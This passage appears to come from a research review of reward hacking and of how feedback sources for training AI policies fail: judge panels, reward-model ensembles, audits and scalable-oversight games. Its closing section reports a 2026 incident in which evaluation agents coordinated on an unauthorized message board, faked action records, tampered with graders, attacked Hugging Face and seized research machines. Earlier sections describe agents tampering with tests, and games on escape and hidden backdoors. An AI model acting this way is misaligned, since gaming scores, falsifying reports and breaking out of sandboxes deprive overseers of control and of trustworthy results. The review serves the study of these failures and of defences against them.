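The nine-judge panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and its best judge was right 71.8 per cent of the time. If the judges had kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent votes, even with access to the correct answers.

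Kohli chose many sentence pairs that people disagree about, so shared errors may be less common on clearer tasks. But a separate test in which the judges chose the better of two replies gave a similar result, with nine judges worth two votes. Gupta and Joshi found another method of combining judges that beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two known tricks. They found no test of either approach in training, which would push a policy toward the judges' shared errors.

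### Averaging reward models

Developers have also combined several reward models, hoping that their errors will cancel. The result depends on how they combine the scores. Suppose four reward models give a bad reply 0 and a fifth gives it 10 because the reply exploits an error in that model, while all five give a good reply a score of 1. Averaging the scores favors the bad reply, 2 to 1, but using the lowest score for each reply favors the good one.

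| Rule | Bad reply | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2 | 1 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 1 |
| Average minus half the variance | −6 | 1 |

The average is higher for the bad reply because one very high score outweighs four low ones. The other two rules are more conservative because a low score from a single model can pull the reward down.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared these rules in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, where a large reward model provided the gold label. They trained five smaller reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. In some experiments, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

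When the researchers used the reward models to select the best of up to 12,500 answers, both cautious rules prevented the gold score from falling. Simple averaging did not prevent the fall when labels were flipped. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the fall but prevented it only with a small KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting behaviour. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which limited the policy's performance.

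Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results with real human preferences in *Helping or Herding?*. They also tried to make the reward models differ more by starting their original training on general text from different random seeds, which helped somewhat. On a summarization task, selecting outputs with a single reward model beat the starting policy 85.3 per cent of the time. Averaging five models that differed only in their later training raised this to 87.3 per cent, and averaging five that differed from the beginning raised it to 90 per cent.

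But no way of combining the models helped when they all made the same mistake. In one experiment, about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human comparisons used a list format. After training, about half of the policy's replies did. Training on general quality doubled the length of the policy's summaries, while training on factual accuracy made them shorter and less specific.

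The experiments introduced different errors. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so their reward models had fewer shared errors to learn. Human comparisons may contain consistent patterns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, that every model learns and training then exaggerates.

Later work reduced the computation that ensembles need but did not remove this limitation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a single reward model with three output layers, which reduced overoptimization compared with an ordinary reward model. But the three outputs share nearly all of the network, so they probably share many errors. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that as more reward models are averaged, training on their average approaches the result of training on the true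 reward, provided the models' errors have no overall bias. If the models share a bias, the policy learns to satisfy the biased target instead.

### Combining verifiers with judges and preferences

Sources that work in different ways are less likely to make the same errors. A verifier can check whether an answer is correct, while a reward model or AI judge assesses whether it is clear and useful.

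A weighted average can let style make up for a wrong answer. If correctness counts for 40 per cent of the reward and preference for 60 per cent, a wrong but highly appealing answer could earn 0.6, while a correct but badly written one earns 0.4. To prevent this, the developer can use the verifier as a gate, so that wrong answers earn nothing and the preference score only ranks the correct ones. This doesn't work for essays or legal advice, which no verifier can check.

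Gupta and Joshi review several ways to combine verifiers with models. Answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so it makes sense to recheck the answers they reject. In one experiment, a small AI model did this, which improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6 per cent to the time per training step. However, the policy can then earn reward by fooling only the small model, and the study did not report how often that model accepted wrong answers.

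In another experiment, a model that scored individual reasoning steps was easy to hack when it supplied the whole reward. The hacking did not appear when the researchers used the scoring model only on problems where every attempt had failed the verifier.

A proof checker can also correct a policy's assessment of its own work. Some methods reward the policy for agreeing with its own most common answer, but over long training runs this tends to reinforce its mistakes. One project required a Lean proof of the most common answer before rewarding it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks, almost the same as the 35.56 it reached when trained with true answers.

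*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which automatic checks can overrule an AI reviewer, but the reviewer can't overrule them. The system improves the written instructions for other models, mainly for reviewing contracts. Over about 50 rounds, its automatic safeguards blocked or reversed 13 changes. Six of these changes had lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent.

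Automatic checks can fail too. In an early version, the system replaced an AI judge's grading instructions with a placeholder. The judge's answers no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program recorded 3 out of 5 for everything. These scores happened to be closer to the reference ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system then selected the broken instructions as the best version.

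### Auditing a random sample

An audit gives the most trusted source a random sample of outputs, chosen after the policy has produced them. Suppose a hack gains 1 point over honest work when nobody catches it, and the audit covers 2 per cent of outputs and always recognizes the hack. The average gain from hacking is

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × penalty

At an audit rate of 2 per cent, the penalty must exceed 49 points to remove the incentive to hack. At 10 per cent, it must exceed 9 points. If a 2 per cent audit detects only half of the hacks it examines, the penalty must exceed 99 points.

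The group-relative method does not pass on such a penalty in full, because it divides each reward by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group has four hacks with a reward of 1 each and four honest answers with a reward of 0 each. If an audit catches one hack and changes its reward to −49, the standard deviation rises to about 16.

| Output | Learning signal without an audit | Learning signal when one hack is caught |
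|---|---|---|
| Caught hack | – | −2.64 |
| Other hacks | +1 | +0.41 |
| Honest answers | −1 | +0.35 |

At a 2 per cent audit rate, only about 8 per cent of these groups would contain a caught hack. The average signal for a hack across all groups is still about +0.9, so training strongly encourages hacking. Raising the penalty to a million points would barely help, because no signal in a group of eight can fall below −2.65.

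Developers can remove the division, as Turtel and colleagues did in their forecasting experiment. The penalty then has the intended effect on average, but it acts through rare, very large updates. Many training programs limit the size of each update, which would weaken the penalty again.

The trusted source could instead score whole groups, ranking honest answers above hacks. But after the division, an audited group counts no more than any other, so if trusted scores simply reverse the signals in this example, audits must cover more than half the groups to outweigh the faulty scores.

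This roughly fits the experiments in which Egashira and colleagues planted verifier errors. Gupta and Joshi report that using a perfectly accurate verifier on every tenth training step helped policies that would otherwise have stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the feature that the faulty verifier rewarded.

Choosing what to check can make a limited number of trusted scores more useful. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, true answers for 20 per cent of problems prevented a collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose problems at random. However, a policy might learn to hack in ways that don't trigger a targeted check, so some random audits are useful too.

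Expert audits cost much less when used to detect hacks than when used to supply reward. If 1 per cent of outputs contain a hack, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. At $86 to $164 per expert review, that sample would cost $26,000 to $49,000, compared with $1.7 million to $3.3 million for auditing 2 per cent of a million outputs. If the experts recognize the hack, the developer can stop training and fix the feedback source.

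### How many true labels a judge can replace

A developer who wants to know how often a policy is right, and not just whether it ever hacks, needs more true labels. An AI judge can reduce that number. Suppose the judge accepts 80 per cent of 100,000 outputs. In a random sample of 500 outputs with true labels, it also accepts 80 per cent, but only 70 per cent are correct. The developer can subtract this 10-point bias and estimate the policy's accuracy at 70 per cent. The general formula is

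estimated accuracy = judge's average on the large sample + average of (true score − judge's score) on the labelled sample

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, even with unlimited judge scores, a labelled sample can be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times its actual size, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. If the judge is right about the outputs no more often than the policy is right about the task, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

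The limit applies even to a judge that is right 90 per cent of the time. If the policy is also right 90 per cent of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is just as accurate but provides no information. A better judge might reject every wrong answer and one in nine of the right ones. It would also be right 90 per cent of the time, but ρ² would be about 0.44, so the developer would need about 560 true labels instead of 1,000.

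Experiments by Dorner and colleagues usually showed savings well below this limit. With yes-or-no scores, they found a saving of more than half only when a leading model judged a much weaker one. The proof also applies to a crowdworker or a panel of AI judges that is no more accurate than the policy. The proof assumes random sampling and an unbiased estimate, but the researchers found that more careful sampling rarely improved the result beyond a factor of two.

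A judge can reduce the need for true labels further when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the policy, it could reduce that need by up to three-quarters. A critic might help achieve this by pointing out flaws that the judge can confirm.

### Holding a source back

A held-back source scores the policy's outputs but doesn't affect its training. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an early example from 2022, in which Bai and colleagues split human comparisons in two and trained a reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward and the other measured progress. The policy improved according to both models, but a gap opened between the two scores as the policy moved further from its starting behaviour.

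Zhang used the same approach to show how much weak tests for code inflated the training reward. The two test suites shared no tests for 313 of the 378 tasks.

A source held back from training can still share blind spots with the source used in training. The two reward models in the 2022 experiment started from the same pretrained model, which may have hidden some of the hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that a large reward model trained on the same comparisons as the smaller ones detected less hacking than PaLM 2, a Google model that had not seen those comparisons. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies also learned to fool GPT-4.1 without training on its scores.

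Wahi limits what the optimizing system can learn from held-back cases by reporting only their overall pass rate. On the largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-back cases, which suggests that most of the improvement was real. When Wahi tuned a judge on 15 software projects, the judge matched the reference scores 80 per cent of the time on those projects but only 51.9 per cent of the time on the full set of 54.

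A test can also include cases that a system could pass only by cheating. Wahi discovered the value of such cases by accident, when a faulty contract case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. One agent passed all 47 cases, including the faulty one, because it had found files containing the expected answers. Without access to the files, it passed 68.1 per cent.

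### When the held-back source becomes a target

Suppose a policy trains on source A, and the developer notices that A sometimes scores an output much higher than held-back source B does. The obvious response is to subtract the difference from the reward whenever A's score is higher:

reward = A − (A − B) = B

The policy's reward is now the lower of the two scores, so it scores well only when both A and B approve. This may be a better reward than A's score alone, but the policy now gains by fooling B as well. Once it succeeds, the two scores agree again and the developer no longer has a warning.

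A smaller penalty doesn't avoid the problem, because any reward for raising B's score gives the policy something to exploit. Leaving a third source out of the reward restores the warning, but only until the developer adds that source to the reward too. The third source must also make different mistakes from the other two.

A developer can gradually optimize against a held-back source by using it to choose between versions of a policy, even without changing the reward. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 80 per cent, and the developer tests each on a separate random sample of 1,000 outputs. By chance, the highest-scoring version will score about 2.4 percentage points too high on average. But choosing one version from 20 provides far less information about the source than a million training rewards would, so a source used only for occasional checks remains useful for much longer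 than one used for training.

Detailed explanations reveal more about what a reviewer will accept. In Wahi's system, a model that proposes changes gets up to three attempts to satisfy an AI reviewer and remembers the reviewer's objections. Wahi acknowledges that the model's proposals can come to suit the reviewer instead of improving the task.

When feedback sources disagree, a developer can investigate the one used for training without adding a penalty for the disagreement. For example, if held-back tests show that a program handles empty lists incorrectly, the developer can add empty-list cases to the training tests and look for similar gaps. The developer then needs new held-back tests, because the old ones have already influenced the reward. This takes more work than an automatic penalty, and someone has to understand why the sources disagreed.

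## Whether any source stays out of reach as systems grow more capable

Most of the policies in these experiments were small, so a source that resisted their influence might still fail against a more capable system. Three abilities could help a policy raise its score without doing better work, and whether a source holds up depends largely on which of them grow.

A policy may become more persuasive, which threatens any source that reads its words. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems already changed people's opinions more than elite debaters did. A policy may also get better at finding a source's blind spots, which takes patience and technical skill. The Lean faults of July 2026 showed that current models can help people find errors even in a small program that experts had studied closely.

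A more capable system may also gain access to the files, computers and accounts that produce or store scores. Developers grant some of this access when they give an agent a command line or a web browser. An agent that is good at breaking into computers can gain more.

| Source | Persuasion | Blind spots | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Yes, tailored to each user | Faults that users don't notice | What users see, and which users stay |
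| Paid raters | Yes, on work they can't check | Shared biases and errors in the reward model | Stored ratings and the reward model |
| AI judges and critics | Yes, including text aimed at the judge | Many, and the policy can search for them at machine speed | The judge's instructions, settings and parameters |
| Answer checkers and test suites | No | Missing tests and crude matching rules | Tests, answer keys and the computer that runs them |
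| Proof checkers | Only of whoever approves the formal statement | Kernel bugs and misstated theorems | The computer that runs the kernel |
| Later events | Only if people act on the forecast | Consistent errors in recording outcomes | The records, and the event itself |

Using a program to do the scoring mostly removes the threat of persuasion. But every source remains vulnerable to a system that gains access to it, because every score has to be calculated and stored somewhere.

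### The case that sources keep up

Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. Anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, though solving it may take an hour. When checking is easier, an evaluator doesn't have to be as capable as the policy. Kleppmann's argument for AI-written proofs relies on an extreme difference in difficulty between the two tasks.

Evaluators also improve as the systems they judge do, since a developer can use each new model as a judge. Developers can give them better evidence too. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an AI judge that assesses web pages by opening them in a browser and using them as a visitor would. It resisted the trick of writing more code, which worked on judges that only read the code.

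Developers can also repair faults once they find them. When the Qwen Team trained agents to fix real software bugs, some agents looked up the official fix or tampered with the tests. The team filtered out tasks whose tests didn't match their instructions and monitored agents throughout each attempt. Across three sets of tasks, the share solved by hacking fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, while the share solved legitimately rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent. These figures include only the hacks that the team's methods recognized.

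The team's analysis of training runs suggests that limiting access helps. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still interfered with the evaluation machinery in 8.25 per cent of attempts, but only 41 per cent of those attempts passed, compared with 60 per cent overall. Attempts in which agents retrieved a copy of the solution passed 72 per cent of the time. The pass rate for attempts with tampering may be low partly because agents tampered mainly when they were stuck on harder tasks.

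### The case that they fall behind

Despite these repairs, the Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as policies become more capable. It argues that for coding agents, checking work has become harder than producing it. People often can't state everything they want until they see a result that lacks it. For example, a customer who orders a booking website may not think to forbid two people from reserving the same seat. Training then widens the gap between what the developer measures and what the customer wants, because the policy learns to exploit it. The team proposes to keep rebuilding the evaluator as the policy improves.

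The team's experiments better support the claim that rules need repairs than the claim that every fixed rule must fail. They cover four kinds of evaluation, but none tests one unchanged rule against a long series of increasingly strong policies. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit their reward model more, though they compared only two sizes. Zhang's weak tests did little damage, and Zhang treats the team's claim as a hypothesis about larger scales that experiments on small models can't settle.

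The Qwen Team also appeals to Rice's theorem, which says that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But a developer doesn't need to decide every case. A proof checker can avoid accepting bad programs by rejecting any program that comes without a valid proof, though it will also reject some good ones. So the two sides are often talking about different tasks. Checking is easy when someone has stated the requirement precisely and the policy must supply evidence that a program can verify, but hard when the evaluator has to work out what the user wanted and search a large piece of work for anything that falls short.

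Better policies may also make mistakes that are harder to see. Zhang cites a 2025 study by Yefan Zhou and colleagues that found this in mathematics, factual knowledge and language reasoning. In Zhang's own exploratory test, leading models judged programs that had passed weak tests but failed stronger ones. Even the best judge did far worse on programs by two leading models than on those by a weaker policy. The two groups differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause. One likely cause is that a capable model avoids or corrects its obvious mistakes, leaving those a similar model would also miss.

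A stronger policy can produce fewer undetected errors even if its errors are harder to detect. If a weak policy is wrong 40 per cent of the time and the judge catches half of its mistakes, 20 per cent of its outputs are undetected errors. If a stronger policy is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the judge catches only a fifth of its mistakes, 8 per cent of its outputs are undetected errors. But developers keep moving to harder tasks during training, so the error rate can stay high while the errors become harder to catch.

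Upgrading the judge along with the policy also has a weakness. Yang and colleagues warn that policies and judges may adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stagnates or declines.

### How oversight varies with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play games in which an attacker tries to defeat oversight and a guard tries to stop it. Each model received one rating as a guard and another as an attacker, using the Elo system from chess:

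P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − guard's rating) / 400))

A guard with the same rating as the attacker wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9 per cent of the time.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off once the model plays perfectly. A simple counting game showed this pattern. The slopes of the rising part indicate whether progress favours the guard or the attacker.

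| Game | What happens | Whose rating rises faster with ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | One hidden player tries to avoid exposure by five others | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a judge | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | The attacker hides a harmful function in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The attacker plays an AI trying to escape in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

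The debate result looks much better than it is, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. Guards gained more from general ability in three of the four games, but that didn't make up for a 400-point gap. Estimated success generally fell further as the gap grew.

The percentages assume that developers may close the gap in steps, with a trusted model supervising one slightly stronger than itself, which then supervises the next. Suppose the final attacker is 500 points more capable than the first guard, but a guard has a 200-point advantage in the game over an attacker of equal ability. If both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, a single step leaves the guard 300 points behind, with a 15 per cent chance of success. With two steps, each guard is 50 points behind and has a 43 per cent chance. Both steps must succeed, so the overall chance is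 18 per cent. A third step would lower it to 16 per cent.

This calculation treats the steps as independent. But a model that wrongly passes the first step becomes the guard in the second, where it might help the next attacker. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between steps could compound errors. Their projections also assume that skill never levels off. Chatbot Arena ratings reward agreeable answers as well as capable ones.

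The games are also a limited guide to training. The researchers told the attackers to deceive, and no attacker learned from repeated attempts against the same guard. A guard that stops 90 per cent of attacks would do well in a game, but in training, an attack that succeeds one time in ten still receives more reward on average than honest work that succeeds one time in twenty. It also isn't clear that the gap is the right quantity to track, because Wang's experiments could not separate the effect of a judge's lead over the policy from the effect of the judge's own quality.

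Even Backdoor Code, the game that favoured attackers, gives little evidence that stronger models hide their faults better. More capable attackers won more often because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked, but they were no better at getting a working backdoor past the guard.

### Whether reward hacking is an equilibrium

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use a model that economists developed for workers whose pay depends on only some of their duties. An output has several qualities, and the evaluation measures some of them. The system divides a limited amount of effort among them according to these weights:

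- Measured quality: λ × weight in the reward + (1 − λ) × true importance
- Unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × true importance

The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the score drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's real aims.

Suppose a coding agent has ten hours to make a program work and make it secure, but the tests measure only whether it works. Each quality has a weight of 1 and equals the square root of the hours spent on it. The ideal split is five hours each, for a total quality of 4.47. If λ is 0.5, the agent spends eight hours on making the program work and two on security, and the total falls to 4.24. If λ is 0.9, it spends about six minutes on security, and the total falls to 3.46.

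Wang and Huang prove that whenever the evaluation ignores some qualities, a system like this falls short of the ideal and never gives those qualities more effort than they would ideally get. The proof assumes that λ is above zero, meaning that the score pulls the system away from the developer's aims. That assumption is reasonable for systems trained on scores, but the size of the loss depends on how strong the pull is.

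The proof also doesn't show that more capable systems do worse. If the agent in the example with λ at 0.5 could do twenty hours' work instead of ten, security would get four hours instead of two, though still less than the ideal. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, gains in the measured attributes eventually use up the resources that the other attributes depend on.

A second proof concerns agents with many tools. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds a quality to evaluate, and that at least a fixed share of pairs of tools adds another, such as whether the agent correctly passed a search result to a spreadsheet. If every pair counts, 10 tools create 55 qualities and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who runs five checks per tool would cover 91 per cent of the qualities with 10 tools but only 10 per cent with 100. As tools are added, coverage shrinks towards zero unless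 spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs.

This conclusion holds only if each interaction must be checked separately. One test of the final spreadsheet might catch errors from dozens of interactions. Wang and Huang reply that a single overall score provides only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. But in their model the developer's objective is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and a score equal to that sum would cause no distortion. A proof kernel likewise gives one verdict after checking every step. Wang and Huang accept that their model doesn't apply when an evaluation covers every quality, and mention formal verification as a case where such coverage is technically possible.

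So far the system has taken the evaluation as given, but Wang and Huang also conjecture what would happen if it could put effort into making its outputs harder to evaluate. At low capability, the system would gain more from honest work. As capability grows, each additional hour of honest work would add less, until above some threshold the system would gain more by putting part of its effort into weakening the evaluation. Just above that threshold, a more capable system might serve the developer worse than a less capable one, which Wang and Huang call a capability trap.

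They acknowledge that they have not proved this. The argument assumes that the evaluation never covers more as the system grows more capable, which is false if the developer upgrades the evaluation in time. They also haven't shown in general that the advantage of manipulation over honest work keeps growing with capability. The argument also requires that the system have some way to weaken the evaluation, such as through the long arguments a judge reads. If a checker reads only a final number, the system has no way to do this unless it can access the checker itself.

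### When agents tried to find out how they were scored

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents worked hard to reach their scorer. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a security evaluation in which an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorized message board that one agent had started, and that about 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible by mistake. They soon worked out how to produce the right flags without breaking in, but they had read the published description of ExploitGym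 and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag.

The agents tried to get around this supposed check by replacing the software they had to attack with an easier version, faking the records of their actions, and tampering with the grading. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. METR examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and found faked results of the agents' actions, all small, in about 7 per cent of them. The agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when the period METR studied ended.

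*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the check did not exist. OpenAI's version of the scorer looked only at the flag, so the attack did nothing to improve the agents' scores. The paper also reports that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. This fits the reasoning behind the capability trap, since agents with nothing to gain from honest work tried to influence the evaluation instead. It also resembles the train puzzles, where models took more shortcuts on harder problems and when they reasoned for longer.

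Some agents later got further into OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July, they used a publicly known software flaw to take control of the machine running their test environment. Agents also gained administrator access to a cluster of the company's research computers. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. Some of it came from a separate run of a different internal model, whose agents used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

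The July attack took place during testing, so it could not have trained the models. But OpenAI found that an earlier training run, which contributed to the main model involved, had reinforced attempts to find hidden files and evaluation code, and that these attempts became more common during the run. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a software package exploited an unknown fault in the testing interface to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward.

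A program that compares two flags can't be swayed by flattery or argument, but an intruder might read or change its settings, source code or records. An intruder may also be able to get a false result without tampering with the scorer. OpenAI found that the agents had planted a substitute for the target software in a shared store, though it found no evidence that any task had used it. If the substitute had run, an unaltered scorer would have accepted a genuine flag from the wrong program.

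The incident doesn't show how often ordinary systems behave this way, because the models' task was to hack, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards and trained the main model to be unusually persistent. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release.

The faked records matter for any feedback source that relies on an agent's account of what it did. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a training method that reconstructs what an agent actually did instead of trusting a logged summary. This helps only if the evidence comes from a system the agent can't alter.

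OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and spending more on AI monitors that read the models' reasoning. Monitors may catch an attack that isolation fails to stop, but they have the same weaknesses as other AI judges. Isolation can fail because of an ordinary software bug. The agents reached the internet through previously unknown faults in a service OpenAI had given them for installing software. A grader on a separate computer is therefore only as well protected as the services that connect it to the agents.
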